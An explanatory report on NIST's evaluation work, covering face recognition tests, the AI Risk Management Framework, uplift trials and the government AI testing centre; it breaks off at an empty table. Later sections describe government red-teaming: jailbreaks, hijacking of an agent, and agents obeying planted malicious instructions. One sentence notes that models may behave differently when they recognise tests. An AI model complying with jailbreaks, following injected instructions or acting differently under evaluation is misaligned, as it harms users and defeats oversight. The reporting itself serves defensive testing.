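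## Face recognition tests: measuring without setting a pass mark

NIST picked winners in its encryption contests and wrote them into federal standards. Its work on face recognition software is more modest. It tests any product a developer submits, publishes the error rates under the developer's name, and leaves others to decide whether the product is good enough. NIST has run the current series since 2017, first as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and since 2023 as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

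NIST's face recognition tests are probably its most useful precedent for AI. Modern face recognition runs on neural networks, and the companies that build them keep the details secret, so NIST has had to learn to judge AI products from the outside.

### How the tests work

NIST first publishes a test plan and a programming interface, which is a fixed list of commands that the software must accept. One command turns a photograph into a template, which is a string of numbers that describes the face. Another compares two templates. NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* opens the tests to any organisation, and taking part is free. The developer sends NIST a compiled library, which is a program already translated into machine code. NIST can run it but cannot easily see how it works, which protects the developer's trade secrets.

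The developer also runs the software on a small set of sample images and sends NIST the output. NIST repeats that run to check that the software produces the same output on NIST's machines, then tests it on a much larger collection of images that the developer has never seen.

NIST calls that collection sequestered test data, meaning that developers cannot access the images for training or testing. Most of them are mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. For its search tests in 2018, NIST had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. A private laboratory could hardly assemble such a collection, and NIST has it only because other government agencies took the pictures for their own purposes. NIST also limits how often a company may submit software, usually to once every four months. Otherwise a developer could learn about the hidden images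 by submitting many slightly different versions and comparing the scores.

NIST posts the results in public tables and updates them as new software arrives. Developers agree to publication when they enter, so NIST publishes poor scores too. No law requires them to take part, but they do because buyers read the tables and a high rank is worth advertising. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier of biometric systems, announced that it had come first in most of the search tests, including one against 12 million identities. It also reported over 40% fewer identification errors at border crossings than with its 2025 entry. NIST states in its reports that it does not endorse products, but a company can get much the same benefit as an endorsement by quoting its rank.

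### False matches and false non-matches

When the software compares two templates, it produces a similarity score. The owner of the system chooses a threshold, T, and the system treats any pair that scores T or more as the same person. It can be wrong in two ways, and NIST measures each separately:

FMR(T) = pairs of different people that score T or more ÷ all pairs of different people

FNMR(T) = pairs of the same person that score below T ÷ all pairs of the same person

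If NIST compares a million pairs of photos of different people and 30 pairs reach the threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. If 50 out of 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person fall below the threshold, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.5%.

A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither error rate is very informative without the other. Developers also use different scoring scales, so one product's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. To compare products, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same false match rate and then reports how often each product fails to recognise the right person.

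### Searching for one face among millions

At passport control, the software compares a traveller with one photograph. In a police or visa search, it may compare one face with everybody in a database, and a very low false match rate can then produce a lot of false matches. If each comparison is a separate chance of error, the probability that a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one wrong person is

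FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where FPIR stands for false positive identification rate and N is the number of people in the database. Take a false match rate of one in a million and a database of 12 million. Each search produces 12 false matches on average, and the chance of getting none is about 6 in a million. To bring false alarms down to one search in a thousand, the owner would need a false match rate of about 1 in 12 billion.

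Small databases produce far fewer false alarms. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, gave the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. At the same rate of one in a million, one honest visitor in 2,000 would set off an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would have about five false alarms daily, which its staff could probably handle.

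The formula does not fit every product. Some developers have built search software whose false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the database grows, so NIST has to test searches directly rather than calculate results from one-to-one tests.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, whether or not the right person is among them, and an officer decides whether any of them is a match. The result then depends almost entirely on the officer's judgment, which NIST's software tests do not measure. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both innocent, after face recognition searches had pointed to them.

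### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By 2019 people were arguing publicly about whether face recognition was biased. Much of the argument relied on studies of a different technology, software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph. NIST had the data to examine face recognition itself. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border crossing photographs. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the others they used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

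Two design choices made the differences visible. First, the test compared people with strangers of the same sex, age group and origin, because an impostor is unlikely to choose the passport of someone who looks nothing like him. An earlier government study had found that pairing strangers this way produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random. Second, the test used one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies had adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, which hid the differences they were looking for. A real system usually cannot change its threshold to suit the person in front of the camera.

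False positive rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. With the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than 3.

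Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces in the training data contribute to the differences between demographic groups and that changing them might reduce those differences, though NIST did not test this. A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied accurate search software with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Because results varied by algorithm, Grother and colleagues advised owners to know their own algorithm and refused to publish averages across all of them, which they said would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

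People drew opposite conclusions from the same tables. Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body whose members sell the technology, stressed that the best products had low error rates in absolute terms. That was true, and it may be all that matters for unlocking a phone. But low rates look less reassuring in the casino example. If the visitors and the people on the list all belonged to a group whose false match rate is 100 times higher, or 1 in 10,000, almost 5% of honest visitors would set off the alarm. The casino would have nearly 500 false alarms a day instead of five.

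### Results since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate. For his June 2026 talk, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. Ten current algorithms found him from a 2014 photograph taken in full profile. Children are still hard to identify. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face searches to the police, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whom the authorities had photographed as young teenagers and tried to identify ten years later.

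The differences between groups remain, at least in many products. Grother also showed results for software that Innovatrics, a Slovak company, supplied in 2023. At a fixed threshold, the software falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times higher.

Searches show a similar spread. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, cites a result in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as East European women. Part of that gap comes from the test database, which contained over three times as many East Asian women and so offered more chances of a false match. But the database was the same for every product, and in another result no group had more than three times the rate of East European women. Buyers who care about the gap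 can therefore choose a product with a smaller one.

NIST may have contributed to the problem by rewarding developers for reducing false non-matches overall, which Grother and colleagues acknowledged was their main aim in entering the tests. Grother and colleagues planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each named one-to-one algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between the two rates. An AI authority could likewise expect developers to improve whichever measure it reports most prominently.

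### Do the test photographs resemble real use?

Critics objected that NIST's tests used carefully posed photographs whose results "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Shop cameras, for example, look down from the ceiling at people walking past in bad light. Grother and colleagues replied that false positives differed between groups even in high-quality pictures, so poor photography could not be the whole explanation. Their tests also included border crossing photographs, which officers take quickly and which often fall short of the official standard. And some agencies had worked for years to improve their photographs, including the FBI, which had promoted standards for mugshots since the 1990s.

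This is a good answer for passports and mugshots but a weak one for surveillance. The 2019 study used no surveillance video and no pictures from the internet, a limit stated in the report. Grother's later results partly support the critics, because they show false matches increasing when the image is very small or the head is turned away. NIST has since added a separate test of searches in video of people who are not cooperating with the camera. It also recommends that owners test the software on their own pictures, which is sensible, but many lack the money and skill to do it.

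The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that the system had generated thousands of false matches. The FTC banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance.

### Who decides what is good enough

In the Rite Aid case, a regulator decided that a use of face recognition was unacceptable. NIST does not make such decisions. Grother told his audience that its benchmarks measure absolute and relative performance and are neither certification nor procurement. A buyer can learn from a benchmark that a product falsely matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Setting a pass mark would also require a judgment that this rate is acceptable, which testing on more photographs cannot establish.

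The right threshold depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. When software controls entry to a building, a false non-match makes an employee try again, while a false match lets in an intruder. When border officers search for people who have been deported, a false match leads them to stop an innocent traveller, and a false non-match lets a deported person through. A shop can catch more thieves by lowering its threshold, but it will also wrongly flag more innocent customers. NIST's scientists can tell the shop how many false alarms to expect, but they have no special authority to decide how many innocent people it may stop for each thief it catches. A legislature or regulator can make that choice for everyone, or a buyer can make it for its own system and answer for the results.

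In 2019 nobody had decided how large a demographic difference was acceptable. Grother and colleagues wrote that the tolerable degree of difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application". So the industry could call the best products fair and its critics could call the technology biased while both reported the numbers correctly.

NIST does set limits when it has a narrower job. Its guidelines for logging in to federal online services include a maximum false match rate for biometrics. In that case the use is known, the harm from an impostor is fairly predictable, and the government is setting rules for its own systems. The uses of general-purpose AI are much harder to predict, since the same model may summarise emails for one customer and control machinery for another. For AI systems, NIST has so far moved towards leaving even the choice of test to the user. ANSI's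 *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

Without a pass mark, a product with terrible results can stay on the market, and a careless buyer can ignore the table of results. But the lack of a pass mark also helps explain why almost the whole industry submits its software voluntarily. Companies would have more reason to stay away if a bad score could keep a product off the market.

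### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a regulator does set a pass mark and requires a system to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. Even a perfect record in testing proves less than one might expect. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

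(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

These numbers are manageable in face recognition tests, because a computer can compare millions of pairs, but they are harder to reach when testing an AI agent that spends an hour on each task. Running thirty thousand such tasks one after another would take almost three and a half years, although a laboratory with enough computers could run many at once.

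Independence is the bigger difficulty. Trials are independent if, given the failure rate, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Even face tests fall slightly short of this. A thousand photographs of different people make 499,500 pairs, but each photograph appears in 999 of them, so one unusual photograph can cause errors in many pairs. Grother and colleagues therefore treated the true limit as somewhat higher than 3/n.

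Trials of general-purpose agents can be far from independent. Suppose a laboratory writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the laboratory has only 300 independent results. The upper bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Agents that share files or exchange messages during a test can also affect one another's results, and one faulty tool can change the results of hundreds of trials.

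The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Nobody has a list of everything that people will ask an agent to do, and some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary tasks may occur every time for someone who has found the right wording. A tester could reduce these problems by writing more varied scenarios, counting scenarios instead of runs, and reporting deliberate attacks separately. But anyone claiming that an agent is safe 99.99% of the time would still need to say clearly which tasks that figure covers.

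### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that extends the method of its face recognition tests to other kinds of AI. Companies and researchers can submit models, and outside organisations can supply the data and the task. In the first three tests, a model receives images and text and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Test Results* at first contained scores for only one model, a demonstration called Example Model 1. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

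| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether a measurement of a tiny electronic device shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct for a short stretch of DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide from three video frames whether an emergency is happening | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

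The demonstration model did badly on the genome test, where tossing a coin would give an average error rate of about 0.5. NIST did not call this a failure, since none of the tests has a pass mark.

As in the face tests, NIST withholds the test data. In its *FAQs*, it promises to protect both the data and the submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not classified. An organisation that supplies data can learn how the leading models perform on its own problem without revealing the answers. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST commits to posting results for every submitted system, naming the organisation behind each, and to publishing summary reports at least once a year. The published results include the task, the measure and the statistical uncertainty.

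The choice of measure can still involve a judgement about harm. The public safety score combines missed emergencies and false alarms with different weights, so someone had to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. A different answer could change how the models rank. The face tests avoid most of this problem by reporting the two error rates separately.

The platform is still small. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models in the first phase. It also warns that a score on these tasks may not carry over to other tasks or data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis", which overstates what the first three tests cover. They measure whether a model is good at useful work, so a model could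 get a perfect score on all of them and still help someone build a weapon.

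## The AI Risk Management Framework: guidance written through public comment

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is NIST's main document on AI. It is a guide to finding, measuring and dealing with the risks of any AI that an organisation builds or uses, from spam filters to chatbots. NIST's face recognition tests give buyers error rates and let them decide which rates are acceptable, while the framework leaves organisations to choose the measurements as well. NIST cannot make anyone follow the framework, but several state legislatures have referred to it in their laws. In 2025 the White House told NIST to remove parts of it.

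### Two years of drafting

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to produce it. Congress wanted a voluntary document that did not require particular products. It also told NIST to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as safety, security, privacy, fairness and bias.

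NIST published a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and full drafts in March and August 2022. It held three workshops before releasing the final version on 26 January 2023, a few weeks late. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, sending about 400 sets of comments on the drafts. NIST posted the feedback online, so anyone can look up what a software company or a civil rights group asked for, but it is often hard to tell why NIST accepted one comment and ignored another.

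NIST revised how the framework was organised between drafts. The first draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics such as accuracy, "socio-technical" ones such as privacy, and guiding principles such as fairness. NIST later replaced these classes with a single list of seven qualities. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises that list. NIST also moved "govern" from last to first among the framework's four functions, because the other three depend on somebody being in charge. These changes made the document clearer, but neither the first draft nor the last set a limit on any risk.

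### The four functions in a hospital

The four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and NIST divides them into 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when a patient seems at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

**Govern** concerns the hospital itself. Its managers decide who is responsible for the program and who may switch it off. They add the program to a list of all the AI systems in use, give nurses a way to report problems, and plan for what happens if the supplier's software fails.

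To **map** the risks, staff write down what the program is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. A missed case can kill a patient. A false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a nurse's time, but nurses who get too many will start to ignore the alarms. The hospital also records how much risk it will tolerate.

To **measure** them, the hospital could run the program on the records of past patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a sepsis program from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, and published the results in 2021. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the program missed 1,709 of those (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis. Under the framework, the hospital would also compare results across groups of patients and list the risks it could not measure.

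Finally, the hospital has to **manage** what it found. After results like Michigan's, it might reject the program, change the alert threshold or keep it only as a second check. If it goes ahead, it monitors the program and keeps a way to shut it down.

A hospital that did all this would probably make a better decision than one that trusted the sales brochure. But NIST gives no figure for how many cases a sepsis program may miss. The hospital could record that it tolerates missing two cases in three, install the program, monitor it diligently, and still fairly claim to have followed the framework.

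### The generative AI profile

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to supplement the framework with a document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST calls this kind of supplement a profile, and it published this one, AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, false answers stated confidently, leaks of personal data and abusive images. For each risk it suggests actions tied to the outcomes in the framework.

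NIST cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 in the April 2024 draft to just over 200. Some readers had wanted more, and *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed built-in ways for human operators to take control of an AI system, more detail on fail-safe mechanisms, and attention to near misses as well as incidents.

The profile comes closer to setting a pass mark than the framework does. Its actions include setting minimum performance thresholds, using them to decide whether to release a model, and preparing a plan to halt work on a system whose risks are unacceptable. But each company chooses its own thresholds and may change them when a model falls short.

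### A framework without thresholds

The main criticism of the framework is that almost any company can claim to follow it. NIST states in the text that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using a system when, for example, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but does not say how likely a catastrophe has to be before they should stop. Two companies could assess the same model, reach opposite decisions and both be following NIST's advice. Microsoft promised in July 2023 to implement the framework, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that promise.

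Defenders reply that the framework's flexibility lets a bank, a hospital and a toy manufacturer all use it. In 2023 there were also no agreed measurements for most of the risks it covers, so any threshold would have been a guess. And a government can tighten a voluntary document later. NIST's cybersecurity framework was voluntary for everyone when it appeared in 2014, but in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. NIST has a roadmap for filling gaps in the AI framework, though it warns that its own share of the work depends partly on resources.

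The cybersecurity precedent supports only half of this reply, because that framework became compulsory for agencies but never gained pass marks of its own. The detailed requirements, such as those for defence contractors, are in separate NIST documents that took years to write. NIST has few such documents for AI. If Congress made the AI framework compulsory now, companies would have to document their decisions better but would not have to change them much.

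There is little evidence on whether the framework has made AI safer. Companies advertise that they use it, but nobody certifies those claims. Comparing the accident records of users and non-users would not settle the question either, because companies that adopt a voluntary framework are probably already more careful. NIST is still looking for better methods. Three years after releasing the framework, it published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (Lane, 2026).

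### State laws that refer to the framework

Texas law can protect companies that follow NIST's guidance. The state's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The profile contains some 200 suggestions, many of which won't apply to a given company's product, so it is unclear how a company would prove substantial compliance.

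Montana took a different approach in 2025, requiring operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy and to consider NIST's framework or similar standards when writing it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made the most demanding legal use of NIST's framework, but it never took effect. It covered systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Companies using such systems would have needed a risk management programme, and NIST's framework would have been one standard for judging whether the programme was reasonable. Companies would also have had a defence if they followed the framework and found and fixed a violation themselves. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law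 relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of decisions, and no longer requires the risk management programme.

NIST's guidance can also matter in court without any such law. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a related NIST profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The AI framework could become one too.

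Because Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, federal officials can change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote there.

### The White House orders a revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The plan's stated aim was to keep AI free of ideological bias.

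Little of the 2023 text deals directly with these subjects. One group of outcomes prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the handling of AI risks, and a single outcome concerns the environmental impact of AI. Misinformation appears mainly in the 2024 profile. An editor could make the cuts in a day or two, but sixteen months later NIST had not published a new version. In early December 2026 the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and NIST's list of AI news did not mention a finished one. NIST may be rewriting much more than the material on these three subjects, or it may be short of staff.

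The White House had a reasonable case for cutting the advice about the make-up of a company's workforce. That advice is not measurement science, and elected officials are entitled to disagree with it. The argument for it is that a more varied team will notice more ways for a system to fail. The method is more worrying than the cuts themselves. NIST spent 18 months gathering comments on the framework, and then the White House decided what to remove before NIST had asked anyone about the changes. People have less reason to comment on a draft if an official can later delete the result by order.

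Congress required NIST by law to define fairness and bias, so NIST cannot simply drop those topics, even if it removes the word "diversity". A future AI authority would have similar protection only for the subjects Congress named in its statute.

The administration changed NIST's vocabulary much faster. In September 2026 "super intelligence" (SI) became the government's official term for AI, and by the end of that month NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department applied the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

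This wording has practical consequences for a standards agency. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, a description that doesn't fit a spam filter. In November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning, intended as a "common language" for the field. The draft refers to "SI systems" throughout, so engineers abroad and on private standards committees will have to translate the term.

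### The AI 800 series and the agent initiative

While the framework's revision is pending, NIST has been writing more technical documents on how to test AI. Most come from its AI testing centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026, and is now called CAISSI.

The first, AI 800-1, is about preventing people from misusing powerful models. NIST issued a draft in July 2024, and commenters included the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank (Titus and Langevin, 2024, *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*). The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), came out in January 2025 with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It cited President Biden's executive order as part of its legal basis, and President Trump revoked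 the order within days. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025, but its list of the centre's publications shows no final version.

AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on automated tests, has three parts: choosing a test that fits what evaluators want to learn, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and asks readers which ones are already established. It asked for comments by email and stated that the centre "does not plan to publish this feedback", although the government may have to disclose it. The Federal Register notice for AI 800-1 had sent people to the government's public comment website. Email is less work for a small staff, but the draft draws on the centre's experience with leading AI companies, and without the comments outsiders cannot see whether those companies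 asked for anything to be weakened.

NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. For example, if an AI model answers 140 of 200 test questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 70%. But if the 200 questions are a random sample of a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 76%, so a rival that scores 73% may be no better. AI 800-4 collects problems with monitoring AI systems after release that practitioners reported in workshops or that NIST's staff found in published research.

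In February 2026 the centre also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. Much of the initiative aims to get people to adopt agents, but reliable identification would also help investigators trace an agent that caused harm.

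### The November 2026 draft on uplift

On 24 November 2026 NIST opened a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for public comment. Its number, SP 2400-801, suggests that it continues the AI 800 series under the new vocabulary. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), sets a deadline of 22 February 2027. That allows 90 days for comment, compared with 60 for AI 800-2.

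The paper *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the change in a person's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model helps them. A test of the model alone cannot measure this, because a model may answer difficult questions about viruses and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, or who could have found the same answers in a library.

Researchers therefore often run randomised trials. They give volunteers a task and assign them by chance to work with an AI model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If p₁ is the share who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is

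p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

The two measures can give very different impressions. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the second adds twenty times as many successes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

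Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. The choice of task seems to matter a lot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In one trial, 57 novices worked on biology problems at computers, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. In another, 153 novices did practical work in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it helped modestly with some intermediate steps.

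The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real practical benefit from AI, because only about 5% of the volunteers with AI and about 7% of those without it completed the whole sequence of tasks. If 5% succeed without AI and a model doubles that to 10%, researchers need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the trial had about 77. It also used models from mid-2025, which were out of date by the time the results appeared.

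NIST guidance could help by setting out how to choose tasks, how many volunteers to recruit and how to report a trial that finds nothing. But a laboratory trial with 870 people would be expensive, and most companies would release several new models before it finished. Evaluators will probably have to rely mainly on quicker computer-based tests and use occasional laboratory trials to check how well those tests predict what people can do.

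## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The centre that drafts most of NIST's guidance on testing AI also tests models. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Companies voluntarily let its staff see some of the most powerful American models before the public does, but the centre has no right to this access.

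### Three names and two missions

The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress passed no law to create it. Its first mission was to advance the science and practice of AI safety, covering risks that included those to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, because a commerce secretary can organise this kind of work under NIST's general powers. Those powers also allowed the next secretary to change its purpose with a press release.

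Howard Lutnick did that in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. He told it to write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign systems and look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but its remit no longer included individual rights.

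The narrower focus is defensible, because experts can agree more easily on whether a model can break into a computer than on whether it treats people fairly, and the government knows things about weapons that private testers do not. But another of CAISI's new tasks, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, fits badly with testing. The staff who look for dangers in American models also work for an office that argues abroad against rules for those models. NIST listed five focus areas for the centre in a March 2026 presentation. The first was the adoption of AI throughout the US economy, two concerned security, and none mentioned safety.

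The second name change altered very little. Trump thought "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the developers agree to

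Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Meta and Amazon, which also develop large models, were not among the five companies.

The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which governments generally use for promises they do not expect to enforce in court. A developer gives the centre access to a model before release, often including a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards might otherwise block answers about nerve agents, for example, and prevent testers from finding out how much information the model can provide. The developer also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid customers to "jailbreak"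 a model, or bypass its safeguards.

Specialists from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS, which the centre chairs. NIST lists its other members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Some testing can take place on classified systems. The centre then gives the developer its results in confidence, and the developer decides what to fix. The centre may test the model again after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

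CAISI's testing can help companies find and fix security holes, which gives them good reason to want it. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff combined these with a way of hijacking the agent and could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

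It has less reason to welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. The public descriptions of the agreements mention no minimum testing time and no right to delay a release, and they give the centre no clear right to publish its findings. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the centre's most detailed public reports since then have been about Chinese models. These are "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and test without permission because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The public therefore knows most about the centre's work on models from companies that have no agreement with it.

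### The 2025 study of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first big study of this kind on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

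Most of the argument was about how the government presented these results. Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open-weight models, called the study a political attack and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. He was right that a model that is easy to trick is different from one built to spy, but a business choosing an agent to read its email should worry about both.

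CAISI also measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The White House had told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to study Chinese models for party "talking points and censorship". This is a fair question to study, but the test included only claims favoured by Beijing, so it cannot show whether American models repeat misleading claims favoured by the US government.

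### The 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the percentage scores below. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks.

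| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
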